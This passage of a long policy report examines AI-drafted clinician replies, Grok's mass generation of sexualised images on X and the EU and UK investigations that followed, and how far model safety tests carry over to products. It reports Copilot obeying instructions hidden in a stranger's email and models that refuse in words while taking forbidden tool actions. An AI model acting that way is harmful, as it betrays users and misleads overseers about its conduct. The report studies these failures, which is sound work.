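| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Average length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Share of drafts changed | – | 24% | 35% |
| Average time | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time if the doctor changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |

Raters also judged the answers that began as drafts to be more accurate and complete. This is the best evidence here that drafts can make replies safer, but it covers only general questions. None of the doctors had to notice that a particular patient was in danger, the task on which drafts did worst in the two American experiments. The raters may also have guessed which answers came from drafts, since those were almost four times as long.

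The drafts contained mistakes. When asked whether surgeons put a needle in the eye, GPT-4o answered no, and one doctor corrected this to yes. Another told the model to delete the sentence, which removed the false statement but left the patient without a clear answer. Doctors also kept some advice that they would not have written themselves. One tells his patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in a recommendation to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong".

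As the table shows, editing a draft directly took almost as long as writing an answer from scratch, so nearly all the time saved came from drafts that doctors approved unchanged. They spent about 21 seconds on each of these, on average. The feature therefore saves the most time when clinicians make the fewest changes, which is also when they are most likely to let an error through.

### Real clinics and newer models

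Drafts save less time in practice than this experiment suggests. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians at a hospital outside the English-speaking world used the draft as a template in 58% of cases. When they kept more than a tenth of a draft, about 86% of its text ended up in the final message. They wrote these replies faster but took longer to read before acting, so their total time in the inbox stayed about the same. The extra reading time may be a good sign if clinicians spent it checking the drafts.

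Clinicians often feel less burdened with AI drafts, even when the drafts don't save them time. *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout* describes an early pilot in which clinicians used 20% of the drafts over five weeks. Reply times did not change, but doctors' workload score fell from 61.31 to 47.26. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of drafted replies, found the same pattern of low use, inconsistent time savings and a lighter perceived burden.

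Tone is another benefit. In one comparison of 20 replies, half of them written by doctors, health professionals rated those from GPT-3.5 as more empathetic and easier to read, but found no clear difference in accuracy. Kind, fluent wording can comfort a patient, but it may also make a wrong answer more convincing to both the patient and the clinician who checks it.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that drafts from newer models still need editing. Researchers at Dartmouth compared drafts from six models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, with doctors' own replies, using 146,000 portal messages. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the drafts were often too long, contained inaccurate or irrelevant details and failed to ask follow-up questions. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health reports in *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase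 physician editing time* that correcting a draft can take longer than writing a reply. However, the researchers measured how closely drafts matched what a doctor would write, and a draft can differ without being worse. The missing questions are more worrying, because a doctor may need the answers to tell a stomach bug from an emergency.

The drafting tool built into a record system may also write worse replies than other models. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compares drafts from Epic, the leading supplier of record systems to American hospitals, with those from two models that a hospital managed itself. On 51 selected messages, clinicians preferred the hospital's models, mainly for completeness and empathy. The gap in correctness was smaller, and clinicians still had occasional concerns about the medical advice. A good result for another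 model may not apply to Epic's tool, so a hospital that buys the tool should test its drafts.

### Attempts to improve the review

Highlighting likely errors is the most thoroughly tested remedy, although the main experiment used summaries of medical records and consultations rather than replies to patients. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, marked statements in the summary that the source did not seem to support, and important passages in the source that the summary seemed to omit. Three clinicians did 75 reviews, about half of them with these marks.

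The marks brought more errors to clinicians' attention but did not clearly improve their final summaries. Without the marks, clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. With them, the clinician or the software flagged 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. But the share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only to 60.3%, which could be chance. Clinicians edited unsupported sentences about as often whether or not the software had flagged them, and an automated check found similar reductions in omissions in both groups' final summaries.

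The software could mark any symptom in the patient's message that the drafted reply fails to address, such as a swollen calf. This might help with missed emergencies, but it would need its own test with clinicians.

A second model could also check each draft. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested such checkers on consultation notes, measuring how often they scored a faulty note below a correct version of the same note. The rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the researchers had added or altered a fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when they had removed one, where 0.5 is chance. Making the model first list the facts from the consultation and then look for each in the note worked better. Two versions of this method flagged 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with false alarm rates of 2.7% and 6.2%.

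Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors in Biro's experiment caught a similar share of errors, about a quarter to a third, though on a different task. A second checker might still help if it caught errors that doctors tend to miss, but it would add little if it overlooked the same subtle omissions.

Warnings have a weaker record. In the classification task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who were warned said they noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who were not. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not clearly differ. Noticing that a tool makes errors is also easier than finding a particular one.

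A hospital could also require clinicians to edit each draft before sending it. None of these experiments tested that rule, but their results suggest it would do little to prevent errors. Many of Biro's doctors edited a faulty draft and left the error in, and a hurried clinician could satisfy the rule with a trivial edit, such as adding "Best wishes". Sharma's figures suggest the rule would also remove much of the time saved. Asking clinicians to record how urgent a message is before they see the draft seems more promising, because they would have to make the judgement that drafts most often get wrong.

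Telling patients that AI drafted a reply is honest, and it could encourage them to question advice that seems wrong. But the experiments did not test whether disclosure prevents harm. A parent who does not know the signs of diabetic ketoacidosis is unlikely to notice that a reply overlooked them. If the notice adds that a doctor checked the reply, it may even reassure the parent.

### The FDA's discussion paper

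On 18 August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, changes no rules. The comment period ended on 19 October.

The FDA proposes to judge risk by what the software does, from providing information to acting on its own, and by what could happen if someone relies on a wrong output. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that riskier functions could require more evidence from benchmark tests and clinical confirmation before they go on sale. But the paper does not say how much each level of risk would require.

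The manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, even if another company supplied the model. For some uses, the FDA suggests measuring how the clinician and device perform "working together as a human-AI team", according to Digital Health Insights. For drafted replies, this would mean judging the messages clinicians send and comparing them with messages they write alone, as Sharma and colleagues did.

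According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the FDA paper also raises the possibility of stricter controls on functions that patients use directly, because patients are less able to recognise errors. Drafted replies are hard to classify this way. A clinician sees the draft first, but if the clinician approves it after a glance, the patient is the first person to read it closely.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for thorough monitoring afterwards, and how manufacturers should detect and respond to changes in another company's model. Both questions matter for drafted replies because a model update could change the errors in the drafts and how carefully clinicians read them. Counting edits would be easy but, as Biro's results show, misleading. A hospital would learn more by having independent clinicians review a sample of sent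 replies against the patients' charts.

None of this would apply to a drafting tool that is not legally a medical device, and the FDA paper does not settle which tools are. Covington notes that some or all of the generative functions now used in healthcare may fall outside the FDA's oversight of devices. MedTech Dive reported after the paper's release that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, although hospitals were already using AI to write to patients. Chen and colleagues argued in 2024 that such models need to be evaluated as rigorously as any software classed as a medical device. Deciding by function which tools are devices will be difficult, because the same tool may answer questions about both parking and chest pain.

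## Grok inside X

Nobody had to approve Grok's images before they became public on X, whereas a doctor or nurse reads an AI-drafted message before the patient does. Many of the images showed people who had not asked for them.

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which bought the social network X in March 2025. It has its own website and app, but people can also use it inside X, either in a private tab or by mentioning its account, @grok, in a post to get a public reply. The account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December 2025. At least 41% of them were sexualised according to one estimate, and about 65% according to a separate one. A small number of the images appeared to show children.

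### What X added to the image model

The standalone version could already make sexual images. In August 2025, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content, including full nudity. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit, describes images and videos from standalone Grok as vastly more explicit than those Grok posted on X. A test that scored only how explicit the output was would therefore have rated the standalone version as the more dangerous one. But X supplied other people's photos and an audience:

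| | Standalone Grok | Grok's public account on X |
|---|---|---|
| Source photo | The user has to find and upload one | Photos that people have already posted on X |
| Request | Private | Usually a public reply to somebody else's post |
| Result | Private unless the user shares it | Public as soon as Grok replies |
| Likely first viewers | The user | The user, the person who posted the photo and that person's followers |

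Throughout December, more and more people asked Grok's account to undress women in photos. On 29 December, X gave users a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent. Two days later, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok made 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times the 311,762 it made in the nine days before, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

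Most of the people in the photos had probably not used the feature. AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for images between 25 December and 1 January, and found that 95% of mentions of Grok's account were replies to other people's posts. Only 6% of the 20,000 images in its sample depicted public figures, though some posts will have shown nobody at all, and some of the people replied to may have been in on a joke. Warning labels and confirmations could do little here, because the user was often the one causing the harm.

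A public reply also appears below the woman's own post, so friends, colleagues or customers may see a picture they would not have come across on an obscure website. On 5 January, one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" about a sexualised image of herself.

The attack on Microsoft's Copilot had to get past four protections, but AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough for Grok's users.

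Tools for making fake nude pictures had existed since about 2019, so not all of this harm was new. As a rough baseline, Conger and colleagues cite Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The comparison is uneven, because a pornographic video is generally worse than a picture of someone in a bikini, and many of Grok's images may not have shown real people. Still, the difference in volume is so large that X must have added a lot to what people could already do elsewhere. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, told the newspaper that earlier tools never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform.

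### How many images were sexualised

CCDH and The New York Times each estimated the number of sexualised images:

| | CCDH | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 11 days from 29 December | 9 days from 31 December |
| Images Grok posted | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
| Images examined | Random sample of 20,000 | 525,000 posted from 1 to 7 January |
| What they counted | Sexualised images of men, women or children | Sexualised images of women |
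| Share | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million |

The estimates are closer than they appear. The Independent reported that almost 2 million of CCDH's 3 million images showed women, which is close to the newspaper's minimum estimate for a slightly shorter period.

CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, 101 of which probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling up the 101 gives an estimate of 23,338. Sampling error could put the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, but would change the total for all sexualised images by only about 1%. Mistakes in classifying the images could matter much more. Both organisations used AI models to sort them, and the newspaper's reporters checked a selection by hand, but people also find it hard to judge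 from a picture whether somebody is 17 or 19.

CCDH used a broad definition that counted any photorealistic image of a person in a sexual pose or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so Musk's own bikini picture would qualify. CCDH also did not examine the requests, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so it could not tell which pictures were altered photos of real people, which ones Grok had invented, or who had consented. The 3 million therefore includes all sexualised images, and the number made from a real person's photo without permission must be lower. AI Forensics' figure for replies suggests that such images were common, but it doesn't give a number either.

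The rise in harm seems to have come mainly from greater use. In AI Forensics' sample, most of it from before Musk's post, 53% of the images already showed people in minimal clothing. This is in the same range as the January estimates, although the definitions differ. A test of Grok's account in late December would have found about the same rate of sexualised output as in January, but no sign that requests were about to rise fourteenfold. The requests became a public trend, which would have spread much more slowly among people using a private app.

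### What X restricted and what still worked

X first responded by threatening its users. TechSpot quoted a spokesperson as saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". xAI's terms similarly make users responsible for what Grok produces.

This is the usual position of a social network, which only hosts what its users upload, but it fits Grok badly because Grok's own account made and posted the images. X and xAI could also have refused the request before the picture existed, which a platform cannot do with an upload.

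In *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, Fatimah (2026) quotes a more apologetic post from Grok's account, which mentioned "lapses in safeguards" and urgent repairs. Because that account posts generated text, the post may not have been a considered statement by the company.

On 9 January (still 8 January in the United States), X limited Grok's image creation to paying users. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all afterwards. If those users carried on as before, the limit would have cut the number of images by about 78%. Conger and colleagues confirm that the number fell significantly. But according to Futurism, paying users could still get Grok to undress people in images, so the restriction reduced use without making individual requests safer.

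X added two further restrictions on 14 January, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Grok's account would no longer alter images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. Grok would also refuse to generate images of real people in bikinis and similar clothing wherever such images are illegal.

These measures seem to have partly worked. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. This suggests that X had begun to change Grok before it announced the rules. The New York Times found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. When particular garments are blocked, users can ask for others. Standalone Grok was still generating sexual content in private.

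Restricting new images also did not remove existing ones. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. Engadget reported that even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still view it.

All this evidence dates from January. According to Digital Policy Alert, the British communications regulator Ofcom announced that it would audit X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. Ofcom's later public summary of the case contains no figures on what Grok produced.

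### Two laws that require an assessment before launch

An *assessment trigger* is an event that obliges a company to assess risk again. Snap's trigger was a new and risky use of personal data. For X, a new feature can be a trigger under both EU and UK law on online platforms, even if the underlying model has not changed.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess "systemic risks" from their service and its related systems every year, and also before they deploy any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to children. Article 35 requires platforms and search engines to take measures to reduce the risks, and Article 42 requires them to send their reports to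 the European Commission and later publish them.

The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and keep the assessment up to date. They must also assess any significant change to a service's design or operation before making it. These duties took effect in March 2025, so they applied when X introduced photo editing that December. In its *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026), Ofcom also recommends reviewing the assessment at least once a year and reminds companies to respond to other triggers, such as changes in its guidance on risk.

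The British trigger depends on a company recognising that it is changing its service significantly, while the EU trigger depends on it predicting that the change will have a critical effect on risk, which is hard to know without some assessment. A company that underestimates the risk of a new feature may therefore skip the assessment that would have revealed it. The sensible practice is to screen every generative feature briefly and record the reason whenever the company decides against a full assessment.

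Grok also arrived on X in stages. By the end of December, it already had a public account that could generate images, so a product team could have described photo editing as a small addition to an approved tool. An assessor who looked only at that addition would have missed how it combined with the public replies. The assessment should cover the whole path from somebody's photo to a published picture.

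### What X's risk reports covered

X (2025) wrote in its August 2025 report that all its products go through safety checks before deployment. It also described a process for identifying features likely to have a critical impact, as Article 34 requires. But Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports up to then mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk.

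The 2025 report describes X as it was around 30 June 2025, so it could not have assessed a feature from December. An assessment before deployment should fill that gap. X may have made one for photo editing without publishing it. Vergnolle's finding is still damaging, because Grok was already part of X when the company wrote the 2025 report.

X's method helps explain how a platform could assess its risks every year and miss this one. X estimates the probability of a harm largely from the number of posts and accounts it has acted against. It estimates severity from how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. Together, probability and severity give the *inherent risk* (before safeguards). X multiplies this by a score for the strength of its safeguards to get the *residual risk* (after safeguards).

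| Harm, in X's 2025 report | Inherent risk | Safeguards | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | High | "Managed" | Low |
| Gender-based violence, including non-consensual nudity | High | "Defined", a weaker grade | Medium |

These ratings used data from July 2024 to June 2025. Counts of past violations can track a familiar problem, but they are little use for assessing a tool that makes a new kind of violation easy. X also rated the reach of child sexual abuse material as moderate because users reported it less than other violations. Reports are a poor measure of reach for this material, since people who look for it have no reason to report it.

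The safeguards had a similar weakness. X compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and in 2025 it finished connecting its systems to StopNCII, a service that holds fingerprints of intimate images people want to keep offline. A picture that Grok has just made has no fingerprint in these collections. X also listed other detection tools but redacted parts of their descriptions, so outsiders cannot judge how well they would recognise new images. For non-consensual nudity, X wrote that "there is no proactive enforcement", so victims had to find and report pictures that Grok's own account was posting.

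X did consider generative AI in the report, writing that new models had made it more likely that people would create illegal content, "which may then be disseminated on our Platform". This describes X only as a place where people share such images. With Grok, people also made them on X, and the company could have acted at that earlier stage.

Vergnolle also cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of that year.

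### Whether Grok is part of X

X's duty to assess Grok depends on what the DSA means by a platform's "service and its related systems". Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok, which she says comes in three variants. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way. She wants the Commission to rule that platforms cannot choose to leave integrated services out of their assessments.

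*Digital Services Act as AI governance* (Yaşar, 2026) took a more cautious view in January. The DSA does not define a related system, but according to its introductory text, platforms should consider all algorithmic systems that may contribute to a risk. The introductory text of the EU's AI Act also indicates that AI models embedded in a very large platform come under the DSA's rules on risk. X and Grok also share an owner, and users can post Grok's images directly on X. Yaşar argues that if Grok is a related system, X has to examine the image model itself and may have to build safeguards into it.

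She also gives reasons for doubt. Lawmakers wrote the DSA mainly for companies that carry other people's content, so it is hard to apply to material that a platform generates itself. The AI Act has its own rules on systemic risk and uses the term differently, and nobody yet knows how the two laws will work together.

Vergnolle's argument seems stronger for Grok's public account, which takes requests from X and publishes its answers there, so it seems a clear example of a related system. The argument is weaker for the standalone app, even though the app comes from the same developer. AI Forensics warns that this difference lets the company restrict a function on X, where the DSA applies, and keep it on Grok's website, where the DSA does not. Moving image generation off X still removes the automatic public replies, which caused much of the harm, but users can save an image from the app and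 post it anywhere.

A standalone chatbot can also become large enough to have the same duties. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first AI chatbot on its list, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). OpenAI got until the end of December to comply. These rules still don't cover a small chatbot, but they may cover the same model from its first day inside a giant platform. That is reasonable if the law is meant to address reach, though a user of the small chatbot can do just as much harm to an individual.

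### The two investigations

On 8 January 2026 the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. It opened a formal case on 26 January. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, and whether X sent it a separate risk report before deploying them. At the same time, the Commission extended an older case about the systems that choose which posts X recommends. Those systems could have shown Grok's images to more people.

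MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* argues that the case should depend on whether X could have foreseen the harm. People had long discussed the use of generative models to make non-consensual pornography, so X could hardly call it a surprise. Foreseeability is a fairer test than whether X prevented every bad image, and an assessment written before the launch could show whether the harm was foreseeable.

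The Commission had announced no decision by early December, more than ten months after it opened the case. These investigations are slow, and only on 3 December did the Commission publish preliminary findings in a case against Meta that dates from April 2024. It found that Meta had failed to properly assess the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and criticised the company for not examining specific tactics that scammers used repeatedly (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If the Commission applies the same standard to X, a general paragraph about the dangers of generative AI would not be enough. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

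Ofcom opened its case earlier, on 12 January, to investigate whether X had assessed the risks of illegal content and of harm to children, and whether it had protected users from both. On 3 February it decided that xAI, which makes the model, was outside its jurisdiction in this case, so it could investigate Grok only as a part of X.

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that its staff had found that unverified accounts could, under certain conditions, open pornography that was supposed to be behind X's age checks. X fixed this at once. Ofcom then set aside its questions about the children's risk assessment and children's safety, without making a finding, to finish the rest sooner. It noted that the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted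 the case.

The narrower case still covers the most important question about the launch, which is whether X met its duty to assess the risk of illegal content. Under the Act, that content includes intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. However, Ofcom is no longer pursuing the children's risk assessment, which would also have had to consider legal but harmful images that teenagers might see in Grok's replies. In October, Ofcom had not issued provisional findings and said it hoped to publish another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to block access to the site.

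Malaysia and Indonesia acted faster and more bluntly, and had both blocked Grok by 12 January. The EU has also banned AI "nudification" tools, with effect from the first week of December. Vergnolle questions whether another rule will help if the Commission does not enforce the existing ones. A ban has the advantage of not relying on a company to recognise its own feature as a risk, but it covers only harms that lawmakers already know about.

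### Generative AI in the 2026 risk reports

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that X's next report acknowledges that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but still refers mainly to AI content made outside the platform. This is a striking choice after January. An assessment focused on outside content leads to better detection of uploads, but the risk from Grok also calls for limits on which photos it will edit and whether it may post the result.

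Scott and Jahangir report that most companies treated AI as an emerging threat in 2025 but now consider it across all kinds of harm. Google comes closest to assessing how people use a generative feature. It added the risks that people turn to AI when thinking about suicide or self-harm, and that they form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. AliExpress, the Chinese online marketplace, wrote that outsiders' use of AI has made fake reviews harder to tell from real ones.

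TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that was all the synthetic video on the platform. Without an estimate of how many AI videos went unlabelled, the figure could reflect thorough detection or just a very large number of videos.

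## How far a model's test results carry over to a product

Companies have good reason to reuse tests of a model. Its developer has often run thousands of them before anyone builds the model into a search engine or an email program, and repeating them all for every product would be slow and expensive. But it is hard to know which results still hold once the model is part of a product. Tests of Grok alone, for example, would have missed much of the danger of building it into X.

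### The dispute over safety as a property of a model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that companies and policymakers expect too much from tests of models. Their essay of March 2024, *AI safety is not a model property*, from their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, deals mainly with misuse. The argument has four steps:

1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on what people do with it. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The danger is in the attachment.
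2. The model does not have the attachment, and a criminal has no reason to supply it.
3. The model therefore cannot tell the criminal's request from a marketing department's. To refuse every phishing email, it would have to refuse to write emails.
4. Defences against misuse should therefore sit mainly outside the model, where the attack arrives. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

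The second step is weaker for a host product than for a chatbot. A hospital's record system can identify its user as a nurse, and the company can use that to decide what the model may answer. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) starts from the same lack of context and proposes giving potentially dangerous answers only to verified users, though the proposal is high-level. But more context does not guarantee better judgement. For example, Copilot followed instructions in a stranger's email even though it could search the employee's whole mailbox.

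In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, the AI policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe (2024) agrees with many of the essay's points but objects to its blanket conclusion. He argues that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that choosing between them takes skill.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first made the same exception for intimate images of adults, then withdrew it because a model cannot detect whether the person consented. But they added that refusing all nudes is a worthwhile trade-off, while refusing all emails is not. That correction is more useful than either title because it gives a rule for choosing, which is that a refusal belongs in the model when the harmless requests it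 blocks have little value.

### A biological weapon and a false health answer

O'Keefe's position looks strongest for biological weapons. If a model can coach a novice through growing a pathogen, it can do so in a chatbot, a search engine or an office program. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the information is already online and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, keeping cells alive and spreading the agent. Most of the novice's questions would also be about ordinary biology, so a model that could never help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. This is a good argument against relying on refusals alone, but the model's ability still carries over from one product to another. Their estimate that models add little also dates from 2024, and models have improved a lot since then.

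Evidence that a model can help make a weapon applies to every product that contains that model. Evidence that it cannot help carries over less reliably, because a product may add scientific databases, web search or further training. Results from tests of safeguards carry over even less reliably. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers that pass through their programming interfaces. A product that runs the same model without those classifiers has much less protection, even though the model is just as capable.

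The product seems to matter most when the risk is a false health answer, although Narayanan and Kapoor leave overreliance on medical advice outside their argument and say that studying models makes sense there. As Google's summaries showed, retrieved pages can correct a model's mistakes or introduce new ones, and testing the model alone captures neither effect. The harm from a wrong answer also depends on who reads it and whether they check it.

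The wording of a medical question can change a model's answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites IatroBench, a benchmark in which all five models that could be tested gave less information when a clinical case came from a patient than when it came from a physician. The same model could therefore give different advice in a hospital tool than in a consumer app.

### Upstream and downstream safety

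Engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the assessment of a general model's abilities "upstream" and the assessment of a system where people use it "downstream". Downstream work starts from a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, and traces what could cause it. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it touches frail people, while the most important control for the same robot in a factory may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near.

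A car industry standard allows engineers to analyse a component as a "safety element out of context", before they know which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues found this hard even for an electric motor, because engineers had to consider every possible arrangement, such as one motor at each wheel or one on the rear axle. Analysing one actual design was simpler. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so assessing it separately from a product is probably harder still.

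How alarming a test result is also depends on what the product does. Safety engineers may require fewer than one dangerous failure in a million operations, while attacks on models succeed in tests at rates in the tens of percent. Such a rate would be unacceptable for a system that controls a syringe pump, but might be tolerable for one that suggests birthday messages.

McDermid and colleagues propose using upstream results to list the ways a model tends to go wrong, which downstream analysts can then look for in a particular product. If tests show that a model often leaves things out, a hospital should ask what happens when a drafted reply omits "go to the emergency department". The researchers also warn that two components built on the same model may fail together, so a second copy of a model is a poor choice for checking the first. They describe the link between upstream and downstream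 analysis as a research problem, and have not shown that it works for general models.

### What model tests leave unmeasured

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the case against relying on model tests as a formula:

**B = f(M, S, C)**

*B* is how the deployed system behaves, and *M* is the model. *S* is everything the product puts around the model, including instructions, memory, retrieved documents, tools and the interface. *C* is the setting, which includes the users, their tasks and any supervision. No test of *M* alone can distinguish between two clinics that use the same model in different ways. For example, one clinic might pass on the model's immediate answer to a question about drug interactions, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies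 before it answers.

The logic is sound, but it shows only that a model test cannot guarantee how a product will behave. The test could still be a good guide if *S* and *C* usually made little difference.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also had two trained coders examine 16 benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. None scored whether an answer helps the user check it, and only one gave even partial credit for letting the user steer how the model reaches its answer. This is a serious gap for host products, which depend heavily on whether users catch errors.

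A second study tested three models in four designs and collected 180 conversations. One design instructed the model to help users verify its answers. With this instruction, Claude Opus 4.7's average score for such help rose from 0.42 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 in every design, and Llama 4 Scout responded only weakly. A company that swaps one model for another could therefore lose a safeguard even if it keeps the same instructions. But each combination of model and design had only 15 conversations, and the coders judged the text, not whether users caught more mistakes.

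### Experiments that change the product and keep the model

Several experiments measure how much *S* matters. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) gave models documents to answer from, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave models a record of harmful past actions and added one sentence telling them to stay consistent with it.

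| What the researchers added | Model | What they counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wikipedia passages | Llama 3 8B | Unsafe answers | 0.3% | 9.2% |
| A safety reminder | GPT-5.2 | Runs with a forbidden action | 69% | 27% |
| Encouragement to use tools | GPT-5.2 | Runs with a forbidden action | 69% | 84% |
| A safety reminder | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Runs with a forbidden action | 20% | 5% |
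| Encouragement to use tools | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Runs with a forbidden action | 20% | 26% |
| An instruction to be consistent | GPT-5.5 | Harmful choices | 0% | 96% |
| An instruction to be consistent | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Harmful choices | 0% | 14% |

#### Documents

An and colleagues asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without passages from Wikipedia. Eight models behaved markedly differently with the passages, mostly for the worse. Yet 94.7% of the sets of passages contained no harmful answer, and with those sets Llama 3 8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. One model turned a passage about police using GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. An and colleagues suspect this happens because a request to summarise sources doesn't resemble the requests that developers train models to refuse.

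A follow-up experiment supports only part of this. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled which documents five small open models received. All five were most harmful when a document contained the harmful answer, and safest when the documents were irrelevant. Documents on the same topic but without the answer made two models somewhat more harmful than no documents did. The other three stayed near their usual level or below it. The main danger may therefore be harmful answers in the document collection, which a company can search for, although harmless documents affect some models too.

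The two experiments also disagree a little about whether the model that is safest on its own is also safest in a product. An and colleagues found that the ranking mostly carried over. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found the same for the two safest models, but Qwen 2.5 fell from third safest of five without documents to last when given documents that contained the answer. A company choosing a model from a published ranking could easily pick the wrong one.

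#### Instructions and tools

Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models in simulated workplaces, such as a drug company and a school, where users tried to obtain confidential records. The models could refuse in words, retrieve the records with a tool, or do both. When the instructions encouraged GPT-5.2 to use its tools, it refused in writing 266 times but also took a forbidden action in 211 of those cases. A test of the text alone would have counted all 266 as safe.

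Claude's good result is also partly misleading. Under neutral instructions, it used no tool in 74% of runs. In runs where a model did use a tool, each of the six models avoided forbidden actions only 11% to 24% of the time. A product that needs its assistant to look things up would lose much of Claude's advantage. An and colleagues noticed something similar with Gemma 7B, which seemed safe when given documents partly because it refused 22% of harmless questions.

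These percentages don't estimate rates for real products, because the tools were fake and returned everything they held, and in most of the workplaces any use of a tool for sensitive data counted as forbidden. Rodríguez Salgado's test was even more artificial, because models had to choose one of four actions with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. But a company might innocently write the sentence he added, to keep an assistant's decisions uniform. With that sentence and a harmless record of past actions, none of the 17 models made harmful choices more than 8% of the time. A reviewer who read the instructions without the record would see nothing wrong.

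#### Evidence that safety often carries over

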